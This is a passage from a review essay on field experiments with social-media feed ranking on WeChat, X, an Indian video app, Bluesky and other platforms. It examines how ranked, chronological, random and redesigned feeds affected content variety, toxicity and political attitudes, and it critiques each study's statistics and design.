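Li and colleagues also found, from the reading records of more than seven million users and a survey of 216, that people tend to use weak ties to reach new subjects and close ties when they want something reliable. This fits the weak-tie result from Facebook in 2012. Top Stories shows the names of both kinds of contact, but the average effect of names doesn't show whether an acquaintance's name or a close friend's is better at getting someone to open an unfamiliar article.

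Chinese regulators have acted on the opposite assumption about algorithms. In November 2024 the country's internet regulator gave technology companies three months to fix practices that create "information cocoons", in which people see only what matches their interests (Lim, 2024, *Beijing’s internet censors have a new target*). By May 2025 the regulator was crediting WeChat, among others, with improved features for content diversity, but said feeds still fell short of public expectations (Dou, 2025, *Douyin, Xiaohongshu, Other Platforms Tweak Algorithms as China Cracks Down*). Wang Yanli and Zhang Lijie (2026), in *How can "cocoon-breaking" features truly break "information cocoons"?*, complain that platforms bury these tools deep in their settings menus, and that a feed soon narrows again if the user doesn't respond strongly to the new material. The algorithm the experiment tested in January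 2022 is therefore probably not the one WeChat uses now.

### Who ran the test and who can check it

The result for clicks suits Tencent well, unlike the result for exposure. Huang and colleagues note that an algorithm can supply unlimited articles cheaply, and they offer their work as guidance to policymakers as well as designers. According to HKU Business School, Huang has worked with Tencent since 2015 and launched WeChat's first large-scale randomised test, and both Tencent and ByteDance have adopted Huang's methods.

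There is no sign that these ties distorted the results. The researchers published full regression tables, so readers can calculate the click rates and see that the headline percentage needs explaining. They also share their code. But the tables don't show how many articles were backfill, what share of articles covered new topics, or whether people's new reading was spread over many topics or concentrated on one, and because of the non-disclosure agreement, few outsiders could find out.

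### Whether two weeks is long enough

An effect on reading habits may grow or fade after a fortnight. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), which collects lessons from industry, lists several reasons why the effects of such tests change over time. People may respond to a change because it is new, or resist it until they get used to it. The supply of good results may run out, which on WeChat is a much bigger problem for friends' articles than for the algorithm's. The season may also matter. The experiment ended on 27 January 2022, five days before the Lunar New Year, so people's reading and the articles their relatives shared may have differed from those in an ordinary fortnight.

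The mix of people in the sample also changes during a test. *Enhancing External Validity of Experiments with Ongoing Sampling* (2025), which Huang co-wrote, describes a nine-day test of a WeChat search algorithm on 333,870 people. Frequent users enter such a test in its first days and occasional users arrive later, so the measured effect can drift, and the conclusion might depend on when the test stops. In the Top Stories experiment, more than 23,000 people joined the algorithm group on the final day alone. Occasional visitors were still arriving when the test ended, so the sample leaves out those who would have come in the third or fourth week.

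A longer test could also detect feedback between the user and the recommender. Luo, Yao and Zhang (*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, 2026) studied a short-video platform that sent people reminders to go to sleep. The reminders increased late-night use. They argue that platforms are wrong to evaluate such measures as one-off nudges, because the recommendation system keeps learning from the behaviour that follows. On WeChat, a person who opened a few unfamiliar articles in the first week would have given the algorithm new data. The second week's feed may then have become broader, or it may have settled on whichever new topic got the most clicks.

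In *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* (2023), Huang and other co-authors test a way to predict long-run effects from short experiments. They check the predictions against two WeChat Search experiments that ran long enough to measure those effects directly. The Top Stories study reports only two-week averages, which are good evidence that users opened the algorithm's unfamiliar articles more readily, but weak evidence about whether anyone's interests became broader.

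### When friends are in the experiment too

The last difficulty is that people influence one another, since what friends share depends on what they see. Huang and colleagues judged the resulting spillover between their groups to be minimal. Few of a typical participant's contacts were in the experiment, and the rates at which those contacts shared articles and participants clicked on them were both below 10%. Random assignment also spread any remaining influence evenly across the groups.

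In *Ego Group Partition* (2024), Deng, Wang and colleagues at Tencent ran an experiment on the "Subscriptions" page of Weixin, WeChat's Chinese version. This page mixes articles from accounts the user follows with recommended ones, including some that friends have liked. For two weeks, the platform blocked all the friend-liked recommendations for a treatment group.

The team randomized 4% of users individually, as most experiments do. Among the other 96%, it chose a set of people to study, assigned them at random, and then put as many of their contacts as possible in the same group. On average, 60% of a treated person's contacts also lost the friend-liked articles, compared with 10% of an untreated person's contacts. If people read less when their friends read less, the drop should be bigger under the second design.

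| Estimated effect of blocking friend-liked articles (rescaled units) | Each person assigned separately | Contacts assigned together |
|---|---|---|
| Metric 1 | −0.499 ± 0.602 | −0.960 ± 0.5 |
| Metric 2 | −0.406 ± 0.596 | −0.488 ± 0.5 |

The drop in the first metric nearly doubled, and Deng and colleagues call the interference substantial. That is a strong word, given that the margins of error overlap a great deal, the gap between the two designs could be chance, and the second metric hardly moved. If a person's activity fell in proportion to the share of contacts affected, as in the simplest model in their paper, removing friend-liked articles for everyone would lower the first metric by about 1.4, almost three times the drop found with the ordinary design. With margins this wide, the true multiple could be much smaller.

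The two papers can both be right because they address different questions. Huang and colleagues needed to know whether one group's feed had contaminated another's, and with so few contacts in the experiment it probably hadn't. Deng and colleagues wanted to know what happens when a change reaches everybody. The companion result on sharing suggests part of the answer for Top Stories. A channel that put friends first for all users would probably prompt more endorsements. That would leave less room for backfill and show everyone more of their friends' articles. People would then see more unfamiliar topics than the friend groups did, and they would open a smaller proportion of the articles they saw.

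## X, 2023: ranking switched on and off

The experiments on Facebook and WeChat treated each person's contacts as fixed and changed only what appeared in their feed. An experiment on X in the summer of 2023 suggests that ranking also changes whom people follow, and so what they would see if they went back to a chronological feed. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) switched ranking on for some American users and off for others. Political opinions moved to the right among users who gained ranking but did not move among those who lost it. The researchers were mainly interested in opinions, but they also recorded what each feed contained, which gives some evidence about variety.

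### Paying people to keep to one tab

X offers its two feeds as tabs. "Following" shows the newest posts from accounts the user follows, and "For you", the default, is the ranked feed. Anyone can switch between them, so the researchers did not need the company's help. They used Swiss public research money to pay people to stay on one tab. Working without X spared them the doubts that surrounded Meta's partnership with academics, but it also kept the sample small and left them without X's own records. The experiment began more than six months after Elon Musk bought the platform and about a year before he endorsed Donald Trump.

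The polling company YouGov contacted 13,265 members of its American panel and kept those who used X at least several times a month. Of these, 6,043 completed a first survey and 4,965 also completed a second one about seven weeks later. A computer randomly assigned people to the ranked or the chronological feed, regardless of which they had used before. Previously, 76% had used the ranked feed and 24% the chronological one. Combining previous and assigned feeds gave four groups.

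| Feed before the experiment | Assigned to chronological | Assigned to ranked |
|---|---|---|
| Chronological (1,206 people) | 626, no change | 580, ranking switched on |
| Ranked (3,759 people) | 1,841, ranking switched off | 1,918, no change |

In the second survey, 85.4% of respondents said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time. Among those whose settings the researchers could see, 89.2% were using their assigned tab. The results below compare people by the feed they were assigned, whether or not they used it. The researchers' estimates for compliers alone were very similar.

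The researchers could see some people's settings because volunteers installed a browser extension for extra pay. It saved the first 100 posts each volunteer would see with and without ranking, so the two feeds could be compared at the same moment. In the first survey 784 people ran it, and in the second 599 did, which yielded about 268,500 posts. The extension worked only on desktop computers, so it missed what people saw on their phones.

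### What ranking added and removed

To compare the contents of the two feeds, Gauthier and colleagues had Llama 3, a language model from Meta, label posts as liberal or conservative and sort accounts into types. They checked its labels against those of human annotators.

| Share of posts | Chronological feed | Ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| Political | 46.5% | 50.2% |
| – liberal | 32.0% | 33.0% |
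| – conservative | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| From news outlets | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| From political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| From entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |
| From official accounts | 4.8% | 5.1% |
| From other accounts | 4.5% | 4.7% |

The largest change was in news. Liberal outlets fell from 8.5% of posts in the chronological feed to 3.7% in the ranked feed, conservative outlets from 3.2% to 1.3%, and other news from about 15% to about 6%. Part of this is probably because the chronological feed favours frequent posters, and a newspaper may post dozens of times a day, with most of those posts getting little response. The median post had 40 likes in the chronological feed and 933 in the ranked feed.

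Conservative posts gained more from ranking than liberal ones. After adjusting for differences between people, Gauthier and colleagues estimated the increase at 19.9% for conservative posts and 3.1% for liberal ones. On Facebook in 2020, ranking had raised the share of posts from both political sides by nearly the same proportion. Before Twitter changed owners, Huszár and colleagues found that its ranking gave the mainstream right more extra reach than the mainstream left in most of the countries they studied.

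### Whether the ranked feed was more varied

The article reports no index of variety, but its figures for each account type's share of the feed allow a rough estimate. Treating the five types, which cover the whole feed, as topics gives a Shannon entropy of 1.33 for the chronological feed and 1.24 for the ranked one, out of a maximum of 1.61. By this measure ranking made the average feed slightly less varied, mainly because entertainment accounts' share rose to more than half. This is weak evidence about topics, since "entertainment" could mean football, films or cooking.

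*Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* simulates the Italian debate on Twitter from 2018 to 2022 and finds an effect in the same direction for sources. In the simulation, giving everyone a chronological feed spread each user's retweets more evenly over politicians and news outlets, and made the outlets' audiences overlap more. But simulated users could retweet only accounts they had retweeted the month before, so the simulation leaves out the discovery of new accounts, which may be ranking's most important effect on X.

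For variety of viewpoint, the useful figure is the conservative share of the political posts each kind of user saw.

| | Chronological feed | Ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 5.4% | 9.3% |
| Republicans and independents | 52.4% | 54.2% |

With ranking, the conservative share of political posts in Democrats' feeds rose from about one in 19 to one in 11. This is the opposite of what the filter-bubble argument predicts, although more than 90% of those posts were still liberal. The figures for Republicans and independents are harder to interpret because they are combined, and the same post may be like-minded for one group and not for the other. Their mix of liberal and conservative posts stayed close to even.

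For activists' posts, however, ranking promoted those from the user's own side more strongly than those from the other side, both for Democrats and for the combined group. A Democrat's ranked feed therefore contained a larger share of conservative posts, but also more posts from left-wing activists.

A ranked feed might show people more opposing views partly because arguing counts as engagement. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied posts that conflict with users' own values in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*. According to Petrova (2026), in *Social media algorithms on X promote content that conflicts with your values*, they found that X's ranking favours such posts, especially for left-leaning users, and suggest that users' replies to posts they dislike may be the cause. If so, some of the added variety comes from posts that people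 wanted to argue with.

### Opinions that moved in one direction

The second survey asked people to rank policy issues and give their views on the criminal investigations into Trump and the war in Ukraine. The table gives effects in standard deviations. Positive numbers mean more conservative answers, except in the first row, where they mean more use of X. The p-value in brackets is the chance of a gap at least this large if the feed made no difference.

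| Outcome | Ranking switched on | Ranking switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.140 (0.014) | −0.055 (0.081) |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.111 (0.016) | +0.035 (0.150) |
| Investigations into Trump unacceptable | +0.083 (0.026) | 0.000 (0.992) |
| Pro-Kremlin views on Ukraine | +0.123 (0.007) | +0.007 (0.773) |
| All policy and news attitudes combined | +0.124 (0.004) | +0.017 (0.453) |
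| Partisanship and dislike of the other party | −0.004 (0.824) | +0.002 (0.883) |

Among people switched to the ranked feed, 25.2% considered the investigations into Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed, a difference of about 32 people out of 580. Philine Widmer, one of the researchers, said the effects are small by the usual conventions but appeared after only seven weeks (Dolan, 2026, *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right*).

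The result for switching ranking off is informative even though it is close to zero, because that half of the experiment had three times as many people and so its estimates are more precise. If switching ranking off reversed the effect of switching it on, the combined index would have moved by about −0.12. It moved by +0.017, and the published p-value implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.03 to +0.06.

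The 2023 experiment on X changed users' political opinions but not their feelings about the other party, nearly the opposite of what Levy found with Facebook subscriptions. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that party loyalty and dislike of the other party are too fixed to change in a few weeks. But in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed X users' feelings about the other party in ten days by moving hostile political posts up or down the feed. A more likely reason feelings didn't change in the 2023 experiment is that switching the whole algorithm on changes how much people see of many kinds of post at once, and only some of those affect how they feel about the other party.

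### How a list of followed accounts could preserve the effect

The researchers attribute the asymmetry to people following accounts the algorithm has shown them and continuing to follow them afterwards. Suppose someone follows 100 accounts, 15 of them conservative, and each posts once a day. Conservative accounts then supply 15% of the person's chronological feed. During seven weeks on the ranked feed, the person finds and follows five conservative activists who each post three times a day. If the person goes back to the chronological feed, it will still include the activists' posts because the person follows them, so 30 of its 115 daily posts, or 26%, will come from conservative accounts.

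Someone who has used the ranked feed for years would have made these additions long ago. Switching ranking off would reorder their feed and remove posts from strangers, but the activists' posts would remain.

Part of the evidence comes from the lists of accounts that 2,387 participants followed, which the researchers collected after the second survey. Among people who started on the chronological feed, those switched to the ranked feed followed a larger number of conservative accounts (by 0.17 standard deviations) and conservative activists (by 0.18) than those who stayed on it, but not a larger number of liberal accounts or news outlets. Switching people from the ranked feed to the chronological one did not significantly change any of these measures.

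In raw figures, conservative accounts probably made up an average of 11.7% of the accounts followed by people who gained ranking and 8.0% of those followed by people who stayed chronological. Gauthier and colleagues describe these figures as the chance of following any conservative account, but no whole number of people in a group of 270 gives 11.7%, and they label the measure a share in another chart. Only 556 people who had started on the chronological feed supplied lists of the accounts they followed, and the 95% confidence interval for the 3.7-point gap runs from 0.5 to 7.0.

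The extension provides a second check. At the end of the experiment, it recorded the chronological feeds of people who had been using the ranked one, showing what they would have seen if they had switched back. The share of posts from conservative accounts was 9.0 percentage points, or 60%, higher in these feeds than in those of people who had never left the chronological tab (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 15.5 points). The researchers found no such difference in the first survey, before anyone had changed feeds.

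The raw averages for all four groups also fit the explanation.

| | Stayed chronological | Ranking switched on | Stayed ranked | Ranking switched off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republican issues as a share of top priorities | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Investigations into Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Negative view of President Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
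| Conservative accounts followed | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

The three groups that had used the ranked feed for weeks or years look much alike, and they differ from the people who stayed on the chronological feed. This pattern would be expected if ranking shifts people fairly quickly and the shift lasts.

The same result would also appear if the 626 people who stayed on the chronological feed were, by chance, somewhat more liberal from the start. The researchers asked about priorities, Trump and Ukraine only in the second survey, so they could not check where each group began on the questions that showed an effect. They did know everyone's party affiliation from before the experiment, and the groups matched on it. Adjusting for it made little difference, so any chance difference between the groups would have to be in opinions that party affiliation does not capture.

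Nobody was switched to the ranked feed and then back to the chronological one during the experiment, though some accounts of the study make this unclear. Ekaterina Zhuravskaya, another of the researchers, says in *Social Networks*, an interview with T-invariant, that people kept their new follows after returning to the chronological feed. According to a summary on Nature Asia, the effects endure after algorithmic curation is removed. The experiment supports this only indirectly, through the recorded chronological feeds and the comparison with long-standing users of the ranked feed. A direct test would switch ranking on for some weeks, switch it off again and survey people a third time. Zhuravskaya says in the same interview that the researchers cannot tell how long the effect lasts.

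### Who reacted to ranking

Opinions changed mainly among Republicans and independents, and hardly at all among Democrats, though the researchers warn that their sample is too small for a reliable comparison. If the pattern is real, it is surprising, because ranking raised the conservative share of political posts by a much larger proportion for Democrats than for Republicans and independents. Zhuravskaya's explanation is that people can be persuaded mostly when they are already in doubt. If so, adding more of the other side's posts to a feed may make it more varied without changing the reader's opinions.

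Switching ranking off also changed what people saw, but not their opinions. Among the 599 people who ran the extension in the second survey, those who had lost ranking saw more posts from liberal news outlets (by 0.50 standard deviations) and conservative news outlets (by 0.28), and fewer from liberal activists. They saw no significant change in conservative posts. The return of traditional news therefore does not seem to have moved opinions back, at least within seven weeks.

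### Chronological users as a different kind of person

Random assignment makes the comparison fair within each starting group, but the asymmetry is a difference between the two groups, which people had sorted themselves into. Choosing the chronological feed on X takes a deliberate step. In the experiment, the people who had chosen it were older, more often white and more often college-educated, and 73% of them used X for hard news, compared with 68% of the others.

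To test whether these traits explain the asymmetry, the researchers reweighted each starting group to resemble the other and got similar results. They also used background characteristics to predict who would use the chronological feed. People with that profile reacted to ranking no differently from others, and only the feed they had actually been using mattered. Age, education and race are therefore unlikely to explain the asymmetry, but the researchers acknowledge that personality could still matter. Someone who likes to be in control may both avoid the algorithm and react strongly when placed on it.

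Many Americans say they prefer a chronological feed but don't use one. In YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm*, 46% of Americans preferred chronological feeds and 26% algorithmic ones, though the heaviest users preferred algorithmic ones by 44% to 38%. In the X experiment, three quarters of participants started on the ranked feed, which was the default. Many of them probably had no strong preference, so the two starting groups may differ less in taste than in willingness to change a setting.

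Twitter introduced ranking in 2016, so many of the chronological users had probably tried it before the experiment. If a few weeks of ranking have a lasting effect on which accounts people follow, these users' follows should already have changed, and switching ranking on again should have had a smaller effect than it did. Perhaps their earlier exposure was brief, or the 2023 ranked feed showed them accounts that older versions had not.

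### How much weight the statistics can bear

The p-values for the effects on attitudes range from 0.004 to 0.026, which is moderately strong evidence. The main results contain 14 estimates, counting both directions of the switch and a measure of well-being that did not change. A strict correction for 14 tests would require a p-value below about 0.0036, and the combined index is roughly at that threshold. That correction is too harsh here because the outcomes overlap, and the combined index is itself a sensible way to handle multiple tests. But the results for individual topics would not be convincing alone.

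The registration matters too, because researchers who file their plans in advance have less freedom to pick the comparison that works. Hodler (2023), in *Social Media, Well-being, and Political Attitudes*, registered the experiment in May 2023 with about 6,000 Americans and six weeks on an assigned feed. Its public text names political attitudes as an outcome only in broad terms, and describes one comparison, between everyone assigned to ranking and everyone assigned to the chronological feed. It does not mention splitting people by the feed they started with. (Part of the registration is not public, so the researchers may have planned the split.)

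On that single comparison the effect nearly disappears. Weighting the two halves of the experiment by size gives

0.24 × 0.124 − 0.76 × 0.017 ≈ 0.02 standard deviations

which is about as large as its standard error. The finding therefore depends on the split. There was a good reason to make it, since adding an algorithm and removing one are different acts, and the starting feed is an obvious way to divide people. But Widmer told Dolan that the researchers had not expected such a one-directional result. A repeat of the experiment that specifies the asymmetry in advance would be much stronger evidence for it.

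### What X can explain about Facebook

Gauthier and colleagues argue that their mechanism helps explain why switching ranking off had no measurable effect on attitudes on Facebook and Instagram in 2020. No experiment on Facebook has tested switching ranking on, and one would be hard to run now because few Facebook users have spent the past decade without a ranked feed.

The mechanism may also have been weaker on Facebook. In 2020 its feed contained few posts from strangers, so ranking had fewer chances to introduce people to new accounts than X's "For you" tab did in 2023. Facebook's suggestions of Pages, groups and friends might have had a similar effect, but the 2020 experiment did not change them. The null result on Facebook could therefore mean that ranking had its effect years earlier, or that it never had much effect.

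The direction of the effect probably depends on the platform as well. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), the data scientist Walter Quattrociocchi argues that the algorithm amplifies whatever engages people, which was more conservative content on X in 2023 but might be something else elsewhere. Zhuravskaya says that the experiment cannot distinguish this from a deliberate tilt by the owner. Ranking also raised the share of posts from liberal activists (from 12.9% to 16.1%), which favours the engagement explanation, but users did not start following those activists.

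In January 2026 X published the code for a newer version of its feed. A comment in Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* (2026) argues that a model trained on likes, replies and reposts will favour right-wing posts without anyone instructing it to, because anger draws quick reactions. Nobody has yet repeated the experiment on this version.

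## 2023 to 2026: random, diversified and redesigned feeds

On X, researchers could compare only the two feeds that the platform already offered. Other experiments have tested feeds that users could not choose themselves, such as posts selected without regard to a person's tastes or political posts selected to appeal to both parties. These experiments compare ways of selecting posts, not friends' content with an algorithm's choices, so they are better evidence on whether an algorithm must make a feed less varied than on whether friends would make it more varied.

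| Where | Feeds compared | Friends' content against an algorithm's? |
|---|---|---|
| An Indian app, 2023 | Personalised posts; random posts | No. Users rarely follow one another |
| Bluesky, 2024 | Ranked by engagement; "diversified"; newest first | No. The feeds apply three different rules for picking posts |
| Facebook, X and Reddit, 2024 to 2025 | Each platform's own ranking; five redesigned rankings | No. Every group had an algorithmic feed |
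| Simulation of Italian Twitter, 2018 to 2022 | Ranked; newest posts from accounts the user had retweeted | Only loosely. The accounts belong to politicians and news outlets |

### Random posts on an Indian app

In *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, Kalra (2025) worked with "TipTop", a pseudonym for an Indian platform that resembles TikTok and has about 200 million users. People scroll through a "trending" feed of texts, pictures and videos by influencers, much of it greetings and religious posts, and forward what they like to friends on WhatsApp. They seldom follow anyone on the app, so the algorithm supplies nearly everything they see.

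TipTop's algorithm represents each user's tastes as a list of numbers, learned from the user's past engagement, and ranks posts by how well they match those tastes. From 10 February 2023 to the end of that year, the platform gave a random 1% of users, about 2 million people, numbers drawn at random from around the average user's. Another 3%, about 6 million, kept their personalised feeds. The "random" feed was therefore closer to a feed for an average user than to one in which every post had the same chance of appearing.

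The published results cover only the first month and a much smaller sample. Kalra kept Hindi-language users who had viewed at least 200 posts in December 2022, which left 63,041 people with random feeds and 168,773 with personalised ones. An earlier draft, *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (Kalra, 2024), put the number assigned at 5 million instead of 8 million. The users had accepted experiments in the app's terms of service but did not know about this one, so the sample avoids the volunteer bias that affected the Facebook experiments of 2020.

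The paper focuses on toxic posts, which Kalra defined as those scoring above 0.2 on Perspective, a Google tool that rates text from 0 to 1 for rudeness and hostility. Most of the toxic posts about politics attacked India's Muslim minority.

Random selection moved users' feeds towards the average. Among the fifth of users whose feeds had been most toxic, those who kept personalisation saw 38 toxic posts in the month, and those with random feeds saw about 19. Among the fifth with the least toxic feeds, the figures were 10 and 13. Random selection narrowed the gap between these two fifths from 28 posts to about 6. Exposure to other genres, such as religious and romantic posts, also changed, and users saw fewer posts of the types they were used to.

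This gives each person more variety compared with their past habits, the measure used on WeChat. It also makes people's feeds more alike, whereas Spotify's personalised podcasts had the opposite effect.

This is the kind of untailored feed that the WeChat experiment lacked, but TipTop had no friends' feed to set beside it.

### Sharing more of the toxic posts that remained

The table gives averages per user for the first month. The last two rows follow from the others.

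| | Personalised | Random | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts viewed | 246.7 | 211.2 | −14% |
| Toxic posts viewed | 18.8 | 13.8 | −27% |
| Posts shared | 18.4 | 12.0 | −35% |
| Toxic posts shared | 0.47 | 0.38 | −20% |
| Shares per 100 toxic posts viewed | 2.5 | 2.8 | +10% |
| Shares per 100 other posts viewed | 7.9 | 5.9 | −25% |

About half of the fall in toxic posts viewed came from people viewing fewer posts overall. The other half came from the feed itself, where toxic posts fell from 7.6% to 6.5% of posts viewed. Time on the app, which had been nearly 7 hours a month, fell by 35%. That was much more than the fall in posts viewed, apparently because people scrolled past the random posts faster.

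It makes sense that people forwarded ordinary posts less often once the feed stopped matching their tastes, but they shared the toxic posts they saw at a higher rate. Kalra reports an 18% rise in this rate, which is higher than the table's 10% because Kalra averaged each user's own rate. Users with the most toxic feeds drove the increase. They saw 49% fewer toxic posts but shared only 34% fewer, so their sharing rate rose by about 29%.

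Kalra's explanation is that tastes barely changed, and that people sought out what they liked when the feed stopped delivering it. In Kalra's model, the toxic part of what a person shares depends on the toxic part of the feed (q) and on the person's own taste for such posts (p):

toxic part of shares = q^θ × p^(1−θ)

If θ were 1, people would share the same mix they saw, and if it were 0, the feed would not affect the mix they shared. Kalra's estimate is 0.16, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.04 to 0.27. If someone's taste and feed are both 12% toxic and the feed then drops to 6%, the toxic part of what they share falls only to 12% × 0.5^0.16, or 10.7%. Because exposure falls much more than sharing does, the person shares more per toxic post seen.

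"Seeking out" may be too strong. People with random feeds used the search box more, but posts found that way made up only 0.004% of shares. The same pattern would appear if someone kept forwarding about one abusive political joke a week to a WhatsApp group while their feed offered fewer to choose from.

On Facebook in 2020, people also responded more readily to each like-minded post when they saw fewer of them, perhaps because the ranking left only the most appealing ones. That does not explain Kalra's result on TipTop, where the random feed did not choose toxic posts to suit each user. Kalra's result is therefore better evidence that tastes persist, at least for a month.

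The users with the most toxic feeds also viewed 23% fewer posts, while those with the least toxic feeds viewed about as many as before. In a later survey of 8,387 people, users with toxic tastes who had received random feeds reported spending more time on other platforms, although the evidence is weak (p = 0.06). They may have seen some of the toxic posts there that they no longer saw on TipTop. Political attitudes did not differ between the groups, and the survey could have detected a gap of 5 percentage points.

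A platform could also randomise only part of the feed. In Kalra's simulations, making 60% of the feed random reduced how much heavy consumers of toxic posts shared such posts, mainly by changing the mix of posts they shared. When 80% or more of the feed was random, the reduction came mainly from their using the app less.

### Three feeds on Bluesky

Kalra needed the company's cooperation. Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues explain in *Open Platform Field Experiments* (2026) that without it, outside researchers usually have to imitate a platform or alter what appears in a volunteer's browser. Bluesky, a social network similar to X, is an exception because its open design lets outsiders build and run their own feeds. William Brady of Northwestern University and ten colleagues used it to compare three feeds they had built, and published the results in *Nature* in 2026.

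Researchers recruited 2,000 Americans who used Bluesky and identified as Democrats or Republicans, and randomly assigned each to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the presidential election of 5 November 2024. One feed imitated X and Meta by ranking posts by predicted engagement. Another showed the newest posts first. The third used an algorithm the team called "diversified extremity". Participants answered weekly surveys, and the team analysed about 20 million posts.

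The two main university accounts describe the diversified algorithm differently. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* reports that it pushed down "super-posters", made toxic posts less likely to appear and made constructive dialogue more likely. In Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026), Brady says that the team made no top-down decision about content and only reduced the influence of extreme users. If the algorithm penalised toxic posts, a less toxic feed is what it was built to produce, but if it only reduced the reach of the busiest accounts, the result shows that a few people supply much of the hostility. Northwestern's description is more specific, so it is safer to assume that the algorithm penalised toxic posts.

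On either description, "diversified" refers to which accounts' posts a user sees. In a network of 100 accounts where five post 20 times a day and the other 95 post once, the five would supply 100 of the 195 daily posts in a newest-first feed, or 51%. Engagement ranking could raise that share if their posts drew more replies. Giving every account equal weight would cut it to 5%. The diversified algorithm moved in that direction, but it did not select for a wider range of political views. Bluesky's users lean left, so even a feed that represented them perfectly would contain mostly left-leaning opinion.

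According to Northwestern University, the feed ranked by engagement contained roughly 37% more moral outrage and politics than the newest-first feed before the election, and nearly 80% more after it. Kellogg Insight puts the difference after the election at 57.3% for political posts alone, so the figure of nearly 80% presumably describes outrage. Nearly a quarter of all the Bluesky posts the team analysed used political language. If the newest-first feed had the same share, politics would have taken up about 39% of the engagement-ranked feed after the election, leaving less room for other topics.

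Facebook's ranking had the opposite effect in 2020, slightly reducing the political content in people's feeds. Algorithms that rank by engagement can therefore affect topic variety in different ways. Brady's team built its algorithm to resemble commercial ones, while Facebook had adjusted its own for years, including by adding measures against inflammatory posts.

The diversified feed contained less toxic, political and outraged content than the engagement-ranked one, both before and after the election. *A Detox for Social Media*, from Northwestern's Institute for Policy Research, reports that the chronological feed also contained less contentious content. The universities' accounts do not directly compare these two feeds, so the experiment is better evidence against ranking by engagement than for choosing the diversified feed over the chronological one.

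### What people thought their network was like

People with the engagement-ranked feed overestimated how much their network disliked the other party. According to Kellogg Insight, they also underestimated their network's tolerance of toxic posts, which the researchers had not expected. Brady suggests that toxic posts often come with angry replies, which readers take as a sign of disapproval.

In the Northwestern release, however, Brady says the reverse, that users "underestimated how inappropriate others found toxic posts". Kellogg's version is probably right. People who see more toxicity would naturally conclude that others accept it, so that result would not have surprised the researchers.

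An earlier set of four studies, *Engagement-based algorithms disrupt human social norm learning*, found a similar distortion among 7,295 people using a simulated platform. Engagement ranking made moral and emotional political posts look more normal than they were. A "bridging" algorithm, designed to favour content that different groups can accept, showed people fewer of these posts but led them to underestimate how common some of them were.

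After the election, people with the diversified feed reported enjoying Bluesky more than people with the engagement-ranked feed. The engagement-ranked feed did not significantly change how much people posted, liked or shared, and hardly anyone in the study interacted with toxic or outraged posts. Measuring only engagement would have missed most of the difference between the feeds. On WeChat, the results for exposure and clicks were opposite.

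### Redesigned rankings on three platforms

In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested five new rankings at once on Facebook, X and Reddit. Three came from a competition that invited researchers to submit algorithms, and the team chose the other two. Participants installed a browser extension that sent the first few dozen posts of their feed to the researchers' server, which reordered, removed or added posts before the feed appeared. The extension also sent the control group's posts to the server, which returned them unchanged, so a slower feed could not explain any difference between the groups.

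Of 17,095 people who installed the extension, 9,386 kept it for at least a week and made up the sample. The experiment ran from September 2024 to February 2025. Two of the rankings only reordered posts, using Perspective to favour qualities such as compassion and reasoning. The three rankings from the competition changed the mix of sources or viewpoints.

| Ranking | Change to the feed | Effect on affective polarization |
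|---|---|---|
| Add News | Inserted news on topics that matched the user's interests, from 95 credible outlets of varied leanings, up to 15% of the feed | −0.044 standard deviations |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model rated as valuable to both average Republicans and average Democrats | Downward, not significant |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced the most political fifth of posts with ones that went against party stereotypes, alternating between liberal and conservative | Downward, not significant |

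These are three different ideas of variety. Add News brought in more outlets. Challenging Stereotypes looked for surprising combinations, which might include a Republican governor praising wind power. Because the team excluded strongly partisan posts, users saw mostly milder posts from both sides.

Diverse Approval could even make a feed less varied by the measures used for Facebook. Suppose 60% of the political posts in someone's feed are like-minded, 20% are cross-cutting and 20% are neutral, judged by their content, which gives an entropy of 0.950. If the algorithm replaces them all with posts that both sides find acceptable, every political post is neutral and the entropy falls to 0. The user loses one-sided posts from friends and allies, along with the other side's most forceful arguments. All users' replacements came from a single pool, so their feeds also had more political posts in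 common. Sunstein would probably have counted that as a gain, since he wanted citizens to have shared experiences.

The results do not show how far any of this happened, because Stray and colleagues leave the analysis of the political and toxic posts that participants saw to a companion study. Diverse Approval added about as many posts as it removed. Most feeds already contained the 15% of political content it required, so it mainly changed which political posts people saw rather than how many.

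Across all five rankings, affective polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations, and the gap between people's feelings towards the two parties narrowed by about 1.5 degrees on the 100-point thermometer. The researchers estimate that this reverses about two and a half years of the long-term rise in American polarization. Participants felt warmer towards the other party and cooler towards their own. Add News had about the same effect as Levy's 2018 offers of news subscriptions, which is some reason to believe both results. Participants did not become significantly better informed about the news.

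The evidence is still modest. The researchers had ten primary outcomes, and a strict correction for that many tests would require a p-value below 0.005, but they reported the polarization effect at p < 0.05. All five estimates pointed the same way, which strengthens the evidence somewhat. The extension worked only on computers, and most social media use is on phones, so changing someone's whole feed may have a larger effect.

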